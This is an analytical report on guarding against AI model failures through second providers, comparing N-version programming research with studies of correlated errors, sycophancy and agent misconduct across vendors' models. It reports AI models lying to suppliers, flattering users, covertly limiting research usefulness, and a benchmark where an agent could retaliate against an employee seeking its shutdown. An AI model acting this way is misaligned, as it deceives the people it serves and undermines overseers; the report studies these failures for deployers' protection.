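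Those who managed the change say it went well. Michael reported that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT and found Grok much faster, and Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Both have an interest in the change looking successful, since Michael wrote the memorandum behind the exclusion and Palantir sells Maven. In March an IT contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Users' preferences and the models' speed are weak evidence of whether the new models exceed their instructions when they sort intelligence or help to choose targets.

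The case is also an imperfect guide because the department dropped Claude over contract terms. Staff who thought the model was safe had little reason to hurry, and they might have switched sooner if Claude had started inventing targets. Still, they kept using a tool that the department had formally called a security risk. People who depend on a misbehaving model could find similar reasons to delay.

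The tested alternative can also be an earlier version from the same provider. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad decisions. Three days later it began to withdraw the update, and the previous version was a good enough replacement. Developers who had specified a dated version of GPT-4o in their software never received the update. This remedy fails when the provider retires the old version or the whole family of models has the same fault.

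A shop can also keep the model but take away the agent's power to act. If the agent starts paying out too easily, the shop can send every refund to a member of staff and let the agent keep answering questions. This takes more staff time, but the shop can arrange it in minutes with any provider. It is less useful when the agent's answers can cause harm, such as dangerous medical advice.

A second provider can also help a deployer notice that something is wrong. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported on 10 June that Fable 5 was released with covert limits on its usefulness for AI research, which Anthropic abandoned after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Anthropic had intended the limits, and some of the public might approve of them, but a laboratory paying for the model's best work would not. It could have sent the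 same research questions to another company's model and checked whether Fable 5's answers were worse in only one subject.

Someone has to notice misbehaviour, because automatic failover won't react to it. A model that pays a fraudster still replies promptly and in the right format. To switch in time, the shop needs someone who reads samples of the agent's decisions and has the authority to move the traffic. It also needs a second model without the same fault. In the vending simulation, models from three providers all lied to suppliers, so switching among them would not have stopped the lying.

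### Where a second provider does not help

Two providers can depend on the same third company. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users. Shared outages like this make up most of the downtime that a second provider cannot prevent, as the earlier calculation showed. Deployers add another shared dependency if they buy both providers' models through one cloud company, because an outage at that company, a problem with the account or an unpaid bill can then cut off both models. Buying at least one of the models through another host removes that shared point of failure, but not any dependencies the providers themselves have in common.

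Government restrictions can also affect several providers at once. In late June 2026, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to partners the US government had already approved, according to Info-Tech's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). For a few days, most companies could get neither provider's newest model, though both providers' older models still worked.

The reason for the June order could also have applied to other models. When Anthropic tested the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, it found that GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify them too. Customers who switched to GPT-5.5 therefore had a working model because the government had chosen not to restrict it, even though it had the capability that prompted the order. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding. But Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*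 (2026) reports that Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute also expected customers to conclude that future OpenAI and Google models could face the same treatment.

Chorzempa thought this a big advantage for open models, which a deployer can download and run on its own computers. Dunham (2026) reports in *The case for keeping your AI options open* that Michael Pelosi of Cohere, a Canadian competitor of Anthropic and OpenAI, likewise argued that an organisation should hold the "off switch" itself. No provider can remotely disable a downloaded model, although a government can still forbid its use. But a company that runs an open model itself has to supply its own filters and watch for misuse, whereas Anthropic ran the classifiers that screened Fable 5's requests. A provider in another country is outside the reach of some US orders but is subject to its own government's laws.

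Spare capacity may also run out when many customers switch at once. Suppose three providers each handle 100 requests a second and can handle at most 120. If one fails and its customers divide evenly between the other two, each receives 50 extra requests a second but can take only 20. If the surviving providers serve their existing customers first, 60% of the displaced requests fail. A company that tests its failover at a quiet time won't detect this shortage. A similar shortage may have occurred on 4 June 2024, when Claude and the search service Perplexity faltered soon after ChatGPT went down. Some observers suspected that a surge of displaced users was the cause, but nobody confirmed it.

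The shop may reach its own account's request limit before the provider runs out of capacity. Providers often raise a customer's limit as its spending grows, so an account kept only for emergencies may have a low one. The shop can pay to reserve capacity, or regularly send the second model a small share of its traffic, which also shows how that model behaves with real customers. If it does neither and the second model is full, the gateway may pass the request to the third model on its list, which the shop has probably tested least.

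## What software engineering learned from using diverse versions

Since the 1970s, engineers who build flight controls and reactor shutdown systems have argued about whether adding a second, different program makes a system safer. A spare copy of the same program protects against a broken circuit board but not against a mistake in the code because, as Avizienis points out, copying software also copies its faults. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed this way in 1996. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp describe how its two navigation units ran identical hardware and software, so when a number grew too large for the program to store, the backup unit shut down and the active unit then shut down for the same reason. A shop that buys one model through two hosts has the same kind of backup, which helps in an outage but doesn't stop the shop from issuing bad refunds when the model makes a mistake.

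N-version programming uses different versions of a program instead of copies of one program. Several teams write the versions from the same specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and a separate program compares their outputs and takes the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, the majority would rarely be wrong. Some advocates concluded that teams could then test each version less, and one suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers.

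### The 1986 experiment

All of this depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote their own version of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work but let them use any reference books. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that a common test would not weed out shared faults.

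The programs then ran on one million further cases, producing 241 values on each. Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if a program crashed or if any of its values differed from those of a reference program, which had already gone through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases, and the worst failed 9,656 times, or about 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?*. More than half of the 1,255 involved at least three programs, and two involved eight.

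Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in pure mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed in all 37 cases where the second did. Shared lecturers don't explain the common failures, because they involved programs from both universities.

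Programs that share a mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine error made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) also found that programs with apparently different logical errors can fail on the same inputs. How similar two models' mistakes look is therefore a poor guide to how often the models will fail together.

### The critics and the reply

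Avizienis, who had championed the method at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students objected strongly. They called the experiment a classroom exercise with casual methods, too little testing and too small a program. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on only 0.07% of cases on average. The UCLA experiments that reported failure rates had much higher ones, although some of their test cases may have been harder. The UCLA study that supposedly contradicted Knight and Leveson counted identical faults in the code and never tested whether failures were independent. A later NASA-led study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, did test for independence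 and also rejected it.

They also used the complaint about size against UCLA. UCLA's specification was 64 pages long, compared with six for theirs, because it prescribed the algorithms. That left programmers less room to write different programs.

The critics were partly right about process. Bishop reports that a later experiment with stricter controls and much heavier testing left 11 of 12 programs free of known faults, so there were few faults left to share. He also suggests that the missile program may be close to a worst case for correlated failures because of the way its logic combines conditions. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one program they had studied. The tenfold excess may therefore not apply to other software, but the NASA result makes it hard to still assume that versions fail independently.

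### Why some inputs are hard for everyone

People who never communicate can still fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee explained why in a 1985 NASA report, *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software*. Imagine every program that anyone might write for a task. On each input, some share of those programs would fail, and that share is the input's difficulty. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, set out the result for two programs picked at random:

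both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the answer if the versions fail independently. The second measures how much difficulty varies from input to input and is never negative.

Suppose 1% of models fail on each of nine in ten refund requests, and 11% fail on each of the rest. The average failure rate is 2%, so if failures were independent, two models would both fail on 0.04% of requests. The true figure is 0.13%, because most joint failures come from the hard tenth. If the shop learns that model A has failed on a message, the message is probably a hard one, and the chance that model B fails on it rises from 2% to 6.5%, even though neither model has influenced the other. Failures would be independent only if every request were equally difficult.

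Bishop describes another mechanism, which he calls error masking. Suppose the shop pays a claim if the item arrived damaged, arrived late or was recalled. A model that wrongly sees damage still makes the right decision about a late parcel, so its error matters only when there is no other ground for paying. The same is true of a second model that misreads delivery dates. Both errors change the decision mainly on claims with no valid ground, so the two models wrongly pay some of the same customers even though they misunderstand different things.

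Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that both programs come from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to programs made by different methods, where an input that is hard for one method may be easy for the other. Joint failures can then be rarer than they would be if the programs failed independently. Bishop reports an example from programs for a nuclear protection system. Certain faults in one program could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and faults in its counterpart could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so those faults never made both programs fail on the same input.

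For the shop, this suggests choosing a second model based on which kind of mistake it tends to make, as well as its average score. If one model pays claims too readily and the other refuses them too readily, they will rarely both pay the same bad claim.

### Whether diversity pays without independence

Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that several ordinary versions beat one excellent version even though their failures are correlated. The 1986 data give some support to this claim. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, report that a majority vote among three of the programs failed, on average, 19 times less often than a single program. Based on the individual failure rates, the improvement would have been about 650-fold if the programs had failed independently, so correlation removed most of the theoretical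 benefit but still left a large one.

Hatton also expected the advantage to grow as programs improved. Littlewood and colleagues checked this by removing the worst of the 27 programs, one at a time. The improvement from voting fell from 19-fold to 7-fold after four removals, then rose unevenly, reaching 92-fold after fifteen. The NASA data mostly showed the opposite trend. Voting helped 12-fold and 64-fold in the two test conditions where programs were least reliable, and only two- to five-fold in the other four. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody can tell in advance whether the advantage will grow or shrink as a particular project's programs improve.

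*N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) describes an article by Lui Sha that compares spending all the available time and money on one program with dividing it among three. The single program almost always does better. Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted conversation between software and systems engineers, which helps guard against misunderstood requirements. Similarly, a team that divides its testing hours between two AI providers learns less about each model.

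The value of voting depends on whether the buyer can identify the best version. Six of the 1986 programs never failed, and a buyer who had picked one of them would not have needed a vote. But all 27 had passed their 200 acceptance tests, and even a program as poor as the worst one had about a one-in-seven chance of passing. Voting is partly insurance against picking a bad version, but the protection is incomplete because some groups of three did considerably worse than some single programs.

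Engineers can also use diverse versions for testing before any of them goes into service. In back-to-back testing, they run two or more versions on the same inputs and investigate every disagreement, so they don't have to work out the right answer for each test. Bishop reports that this method found 31 of 33 distinct faults in a rerun of the nuclear protection experiment. The shop could run its old messages through a second provider's model and read only the cases where the two models disagree, though it would miss any mistake that both make.

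### Programs written by AI

N-version programming stayed rare largely because each extra version cost about as much as the first, but AI models have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs. They combined 23 models with five agent tools and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case screening test and were then run on a million test cases.

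| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program, per million cases | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Cases where two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Same figure if failures were independent | about 127 | about 115 |
| Average failures of one program | 698 | 387 |
| Average failures of a three-way vote | 37 | 131 |

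The AI-written programs were individually better than the students' but did worse when they voted. Voting cut the students' failures 19-fold and the agents' only threefold. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different random inputs and reference programs, but the reason for the gap is clear enough. Many of the agents' programs made the same mistake on two of the launch conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For a flat triangle, the first circle can be far larger.

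The same mistake appeared across tools and languages. Ron and colleagues compared 158 pairs of programs from different tools, where each program had failed at least once. In 87 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In the 1986 set, by comparison, no single fault appeared in more than four programs.

One very poor program explains most of the drop from 387 failures to 131 that Ron and colleagues present as strong evidence for N-version programming. It produced more than half of all the failures, and without it the average single program failed about 173 times. Voting is very good at removing an outlier like this, because two ordinary programs outvote it. It does little about a mistake that two of the three programs share, and nearly a third of all possible trios still failed on some inputs. The outlier also accounts for about three quarters of the 115 joint failures expected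 under independence, so the pooled figures understate how alike the other programs were.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a much larger study, with 224 programming-contest problems and twelve models from several companies. Each model wrote five solutions per problem in each of five languages under three prompting strategies: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Nogueira and colleagues discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests, then looked for shared failures among the rest. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest input allowed, 72% did, as one would expect if difficulty drives the overlap.

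Voting raised the share of fully correct results from 88% for a single solution to 90% with three and 91% with five. Nogueira and colleagues divided each gain by the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently.

| What the three voting solutions had in common | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| Same model | 27% |
| Different models | 44% |
| Same language | 37% |
| Different languages | 44% |
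| Same prompting strategy | 41% |
| Different prompting strategies | 44% |

Changing the model therefore helped most, and rewording the request hardly helped, so a deployer should expect little from a second opinion obtained by giving the same model a different prompt. It also mattered which models were paired. The pair whose failures overlapped least, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three solutions. But no combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone reached 98% reliability, and the most reliable pair, which included it, reached 97%.

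Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty solutions by hand. On one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most had the same flaw. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged in it. A deployer who looked only at the patterns of failed tests would have overestimated how varied the programs were.

Many of the twelve models were small or already old in 2026, and the stronger ones had more distinctive failures, so newer models might share fewer failures. However, the study selected problems of middling difficulty, and it would take harder problems to reveal the failures that stronger models share.

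### From programs to whole networks

In 2003, the report *CyberInsecurity*, by seven security specialists led by Daniel Geer, extended the argument to the economy as a whole. Most office computers ran Microsoft Windows, so one worm could reach most of them. The report called this a monoculture, like a field of identical plants that one disease can wipe out. An outage in July 2024 supported part of the argument. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers but left Macs and Linux machines running, so an organisation with a mixture kept some of its computers working.

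However, a company with two operating systems has to secure and update both, and an intruder who needs only one way in can choose the weaker. As with undiscovered flaws in models, supporters of diversity worry that every system will fail together, while critics worry that any one of them will fail.

A mixture gives more protection when its members share fewer weaknesses. Miguel Garcia and colleagues examined 18 years of entries in the US government's vulnerability database for 11 operating systems. Several combinations shared few vulnerabilities, while closely related systems, such as successive versions of Windows, shared many more. The database includes only reported vulnerabilities, so the true overlap could be larger. Two models from one provider may likewise share more weaknesses than models from different providers.

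The cryptocurrency network Ethereum runs on several independently written programs that follow the same published rules. On 21 January 2024, a bug in one of them, Nethermind, stopped it from processing new blocks of transactions. Roughly 8% of the network's validators, the computers that check and vote on blocks, dropped out. The rest kept confirming transactions while Nethermind's developers released a fix.

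Ethereum survived the bug partly because only a small share of validators ran the affected program. The network makes a block permanent once validators holding two thirds of the staked currency approve it, and at the time more than two thirds of validators relied on another program, Geth. If a bug had made Geth accept an invalid block, those validators could have made the error permanent even if all the others rejected it. Having several versions protected the network only against faults in the less popular ones.

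### Where the comparison breaks down

N-version systems run their versions side by side, so a disagreement exposes a fault as it happens. An organization that switches providers usually runs one model at a time, so if that model approves a forged claim, there is no second answer to contradict it. The benefits of voting therefore apply when one model checks another, but not to migration or failover.

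An older design called a recovery block is closer to failover. One version runs, and if its output fails an acceptance test, the system undoes the work and tries another version. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's 2001 review cites an experiment in which a second version recovered from about 70% of the first version's failures. Recovery depends on the acceptance test detecting bad results, and automatic failover does not detect them. The shop also can't always undo the work, since the customer may already have read the message or spent the money.

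Conventional programs are also more stable than AI models. A program that fails on an input will generally fail on it again until someone repairs the fault, but a model may answer the same message differently on the next attempt, and its provider may replace it within months. Unlike the 1986 overlap figures, which still describe those 27 programs, an overlap the shop measures between two models may be out of date after the next update.

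The largest difference is in the specification. Knight and Leveson could call an answer wrong because a reference program supplied 241 correct values for every case. Even in ordinary software, gaps in the specification cause many of the shared faults. Bishop describes nuclear protection programs written by experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland. Every fault that remained when the teams compared their programs came from something the specification had left out or left unclear. The shop's instruction to "refund damaged goods and use judgement in other cases" specifies very little. If a kettle cracks after fourteen months and one model refunds it while the other refuses, the shop has no reference answer to show which was wrong.

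Agreement between versions is just as hard to interpret. Bishop warns that diverse versions can achieve "high conformity to the wrong specification". If the shop tells its agent to discourage refunds that customers are legally owed, models from three providers may all obey, and a vote among them would not detect the problem.

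## How alike the failures of different providers' models are

A backup model protects a deployer from a bad answer only if it doesn't fail on the same request as the main model. Separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, and so do models from different companies. Most measurements of this overlap come from exam questions, where anyone can check the answer. Researchers have done less to compare models on harmful answers, flattery and misconduct by agents.

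### Shared wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and on their own résumé-scoring task in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On the leaderboards, they looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models agree on most questions by being right. On the HELM leaderboard, pairs of models chose the same wrong option on 60% of these questions. Each question has three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would match a third of the time.

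| Dataset | Models | Overlap between two models' errors | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, 14,042 questions | 71 | Same wrong answer 60% of the time | 33% |
| Hugging Face, 12,032 questions | 349 | Same wrong answer 42% of the time | 13% |
| Résumés, 1,800 pairings with jobs | 20 | Errors correlate at about 0.65 | 0 |

Kim and colleagues then ran a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair of models changes the pair's agreement when the other features stay the same. On HELM, coming from the same company adds about 2 percentage points, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average adds about 14. The regression accounts for company separately, so the accuracy effect also holds for models from different companies. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy adds only 5 points, compared with 7 for sharing a company and 8 for sharing a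 base architecture.

A company that buys the two best models on the market tends to get two that make similar mistakes. These models may still fail together less often than two mediocre ones would, because each fails less often.

The HELM models came from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Hugging Face models were mostly open, and many were adapted from the same original models. The newest models in the résumé task, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, date from 2024.

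Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants in its ranking. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Some of these applicants may have suited none of the jobs, but when one model ranks a good applicant too low, the other employers' models are likely to do the same.

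Newer models still fail together. Chen found 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%) that all 67 models in a 2026 pool got wrong, more than twice the rate predicted from the overlap in errors between pairs of models. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer options, there were 12.7% that every model in the pool got wrong. Multiple-choice tests may hide such shared failures, because some model in a large pool will guess right. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected by chance.

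Models from different providers also make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events on the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

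The events had already been decided, some as early as 2019, so the models may have seen the answers in training. Spiro removed the 27% of questions on which all three models were correct and extremely confident. On the remaining 414 questions, the average correlation was 0.78, almost the same as before. This filter misses answers that leaked to only one or two models, but such leaks would make the models' errors look less alike.

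A bigger problem is that the models' errors are all measured against the same outcomes. A forecaster who always says 50% and another who always says 60% have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither knows anything about the events. So the correlations overstate how much the models' reasoning has in common. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

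### The dispute over baselines

"More alike than chance" depends on what chance means. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed Kim and colleagues' leaderboard data with a baseline that allows for hard questions. The two papers share an author, Nikhil Garg. The new baseline gives the chance that a model answers correctly as

chance of a right answer = Φ(aθ + d)

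where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Only agreement beyond this prediction counts as excess.

Most of the excess disappeared on HELM, and it became slightly negative for some pairs. The models may have looked alike because they all failed on hard questions, as independently written programs do.

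But the baseline estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, despite the models' common origin. If every OpenAI model misses a question, the method rates the question as hard. If the data also include other companies' models that answer it correctly, the same failures look like a weakness particular to OpenAI's models. The method can therefore miss the similarity within a group of very similar models when it is applied to that group alone. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of answers look independent.

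They conclude that the HELM data can't settle the matter. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters, which corresponded more closely to who had built the models than to which subjects they were good at, so some of their similarity seems to come from shared origins.

The objection matters less to a shop that only wants to know how often two models will fail together. A forged photograph that fools both models costs the shop $40 whether it was hard to spot or both companies used the same training data. The cause matters when the shop looks for a better second model to use with its first. Another provider's model is unlikely to catch a forgery that is simply hard to spot, but a model trained on different data might catch one that the first model missed because of its training data.

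In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested the objection on newer models. They had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers and compared the choices with reference labels. The three models matched the labels on 91% to 93% of 400 general pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56. In a wider group that included Google's models, the average correlation was still 0.47 after adjusting for difficulty. On 300 pairs from a dataset built for safety training, the adjustment lowered the average correlation only from 0.42 to 0.38.

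This is weaker support than it looks, because adjusting for difficulty could hardly have changed the result. Hossain and colleagues measured the difficulty of each pair of answers by how often small open models erred on it, and those errors barely correlated with the large models' errors (0.07).

Wrong reference labels could also explain part of the overlap. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and two models judge those cases correctly but make independent mistakes on another 4% of cases each. Each model then appears to err on 8% of cases, and their apparent errors correlate at about 0.48, even though their real mistakes are independent. This matters most for accurate models, because wrong labels cause a larger share of their apparent errors.

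Some pairs of models are much less alike than others. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), most models' deviations on 62 tasks correlated at about 0.90, but Claude's and Gemini's correlated at only 0.12. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to find such pairs without marking any answers. They took 38 models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' replies compressed together than apart, which shows how much structure they share. After allowing for questions with one especially tempting wrong option, they found that pairs whose replies shared less structure chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten tests, though the link was modest. Groups of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers in a majority vote than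 equally capable groups.

### Whether alignment failures are shared too

Wrong answers to exam questions are mostly ordinary mistakes, so to learn whether alignment failures overlap, researchers have to give several models the same harmful requests and record which requests each model fails on.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven fairly small open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba on 6,000 prompts, about 3,200 of them labelled malicious by their sources. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 got a harmful answer from at least one model, including 159 that got one from exactly one model and 18 that got one from all seven.

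Mishra and colleagues stress how much the outcome depends on the model, since all seven failed on only 3.5% of the 509 prompts that at least one failed on. But the failures overlapped a lot. The models gave 1,535 harmful answers, about three for each of those prompts. If the failures had been independent across the malicious prompts, about 1,250 prompts, rather than 509, would have produced at least one harmful answer, and about 1,000 of those would have produced exactly one. Some prompts may be harder to refuse than others. Failures also varied by company. All three Google models failed on 43 prompts that no other model failed on, so a second provider would have helped with those.

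Models' weaknesses to deliberate attacks also overlap. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) compares three models from Anthropic, one from Meta and one from Mistral. For each pair, it divides the number of weak spots both models have by the number at least one of them has. The results ranged from 0.48 to 0.69, with the highest for the Meta and Mistral models.

Sycophancy, or flattering the user, seems to be common to all providers' models. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested models on 60 messages from users leaning towards one side of a decision. Every model gave more reasons for the user's side than against it, and this tendency has shown no significant trend since 2024. *BrokenMath* (2025), which tests for sycophancy in mathematical proofs, also found it in every model. Stronger models were generally less sycophantic, but DeepSeek-V3.1 was the most sycophantic despite ranking fifth in ability.

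The models also become more sycophantic in some of the same situations. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that many of the ten models it tested flattered users more in personal conflicts than in conflicts at work. These are averages, so they don't show whether two models give in to the same customer, but they suggest that if one model is weak against a customer who insists on a refund, the shop's spare model probably is too.

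A deployer would struggle to pick the less sycophantic provider from published scores. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that two well-known tests rank the same models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic on the test of factual agreement and the least on the test of social flattery.

Misconduct by agents varies more between providers. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from five providers in 35 workplace scenarios, 25 times each. In one scenario, an agent that reviews insurance claims handles the expenses of an employee who wants it shut down, and could retaliate by delaying the payment. Misconduct rates ranged from 0.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 62.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each model was vulnerable to a different mix of situations.

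Zhang and colleagues report how often each model misbehaves, but not how often two models misbehave in the same scenario. The individual rates still limit how high that joint rate can be. Claude Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved only 0.2% of the time, so it and Gemini 3.1 Pro can't both misbehave more often than that, however similar they are. Grok 4.20 misbehaved 36.3% of the time, so its joint rate with Gemini 3.1 Pro could be anything from zero to 36.3%. Adding a model that rarely misbehaves is therefore valuable even if nobody has measured how often its failures coincide with the other model's.

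Models can also misbehave at similar rates but in different ways. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) separates models that fail to recognise a risky request from models that recognise it and then answer badly, and finds that the mix of these two failures doesn't follow the overall rate of unsafe answers. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) reports that some model families openly break a rule in situations where others work around it.

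### Why separately trained models fail alike

One likely cause is shared data. Providers train their models on large and overlapping parts of the public web, so they share its gaps and its errors. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, show how a gap can affect every model at once. If a kind of case makes up a fraction p of the world, a training set of n random examples contains none of them with probability

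(1 − p)ⁿ

If a case occurs once in 1,000, a set of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it, and a set of 5,000 has a 0.7% chance. Models trained on data without such a case may all get it wrong, and retraining them on the same data will not help. Language models learn from far more examples, but the web may still contain almost nothing about some subjects, such as the warranty cards of one small kettle maker.

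Models may also learn common human errors. Spiro compared the models' biases in five subject areas with those of human forecasters on questions settled before ChatGPT's release, and the two patterns correlated at 0.87. With only five subjects, the correlation could be a coincidence.

Similar training methods, such as the use of people's ratings, are another plausible cause of shared failures. According to *Sweet Talkers* (2026), earlier research found that people often prefer flattering answers to truthful corrections, and so do models trained on their ratings. Providers could therefore train the same fault into their models without sharing any data. But training on preferences does not seem to make all errors more alike. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small models to judge answers, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

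The third cause is training one model on another's answers, which is cheaper than collecting human ones and can copy the original's mistakes. DeepSeek, for example, has released versions of Meta's and Alibaba's open models that it trained on answers from its own R1. A deployer that pairs one of these with R1 is using two models whose answers come largely from the same source. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed. They knew of no public link between the two, but separate training rarely produces such a close match.

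Nobody has yet measured how much each cause contributes. Providers seldom publish their training data, so a deployer usually can't check for itself either.

### One provider's model reviewing another's

A reviewer often checks an answer by working out its own and comparing the two, so it may accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues saw this when they used one model's answers to mark those of other models. This method counted wrong answers as correct when they matched the marking model's, so it overrated less accurate models, especially those from the marking model's own provider.

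A model is worse than other models at catching its own errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written each one. They were more likely to accept their own answers than other models', even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each reviewer was and how easy each error was to miss.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this on 37 open models and nine kinds of task. They defined the benefit of a reviewer as

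gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

A reviewer improves accuracy less when it accepts more of the wrong answers. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and its reviewer accepts 95% of the right answers. If the reviewer also accepts 40% of the wrong ones, 85% of accepted answers are correct, a gain of 15 points. If it accepts 70% of the wrong ones, the gain is only 6 points. Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when models checked their own work and the largest when they checked a different family's. More accurate models were better at checking other families' work but no better at checking their own. The tasks had definite answers, and the gains were largest in mathematics and logic, so review by another family may help less with judgements such as whether to give a refund.

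The comparison also counted a model before and after further training as two families, so some reviewers counted as different came from the same company. Studies that compare errors directly suggest that changing the provider helps less than one might hope. In one of them, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge whether claims were true.

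| Study | Measure | Same provider or family | Different ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | Correlation of errors | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, hard questions | Correlation of errors | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues, judging answers | Correlation of errors | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, judging claims | Correlation of errors | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| *Manifold of Failure*, attacks | Average share of weak spots in common | 0.51 | 0.57 |

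Gorbett and colleagues found the largest drop in correlation, but the share of false claims that both models accepted barely fell, from 9.8% for pairs within a family to 8.9% for pairs from different families. With a second way of reading the models' verdicts, pairs from different families did slightly worse. Both methods read the verdict from the model's internal activity, which customers of a closed model can't do. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same company.

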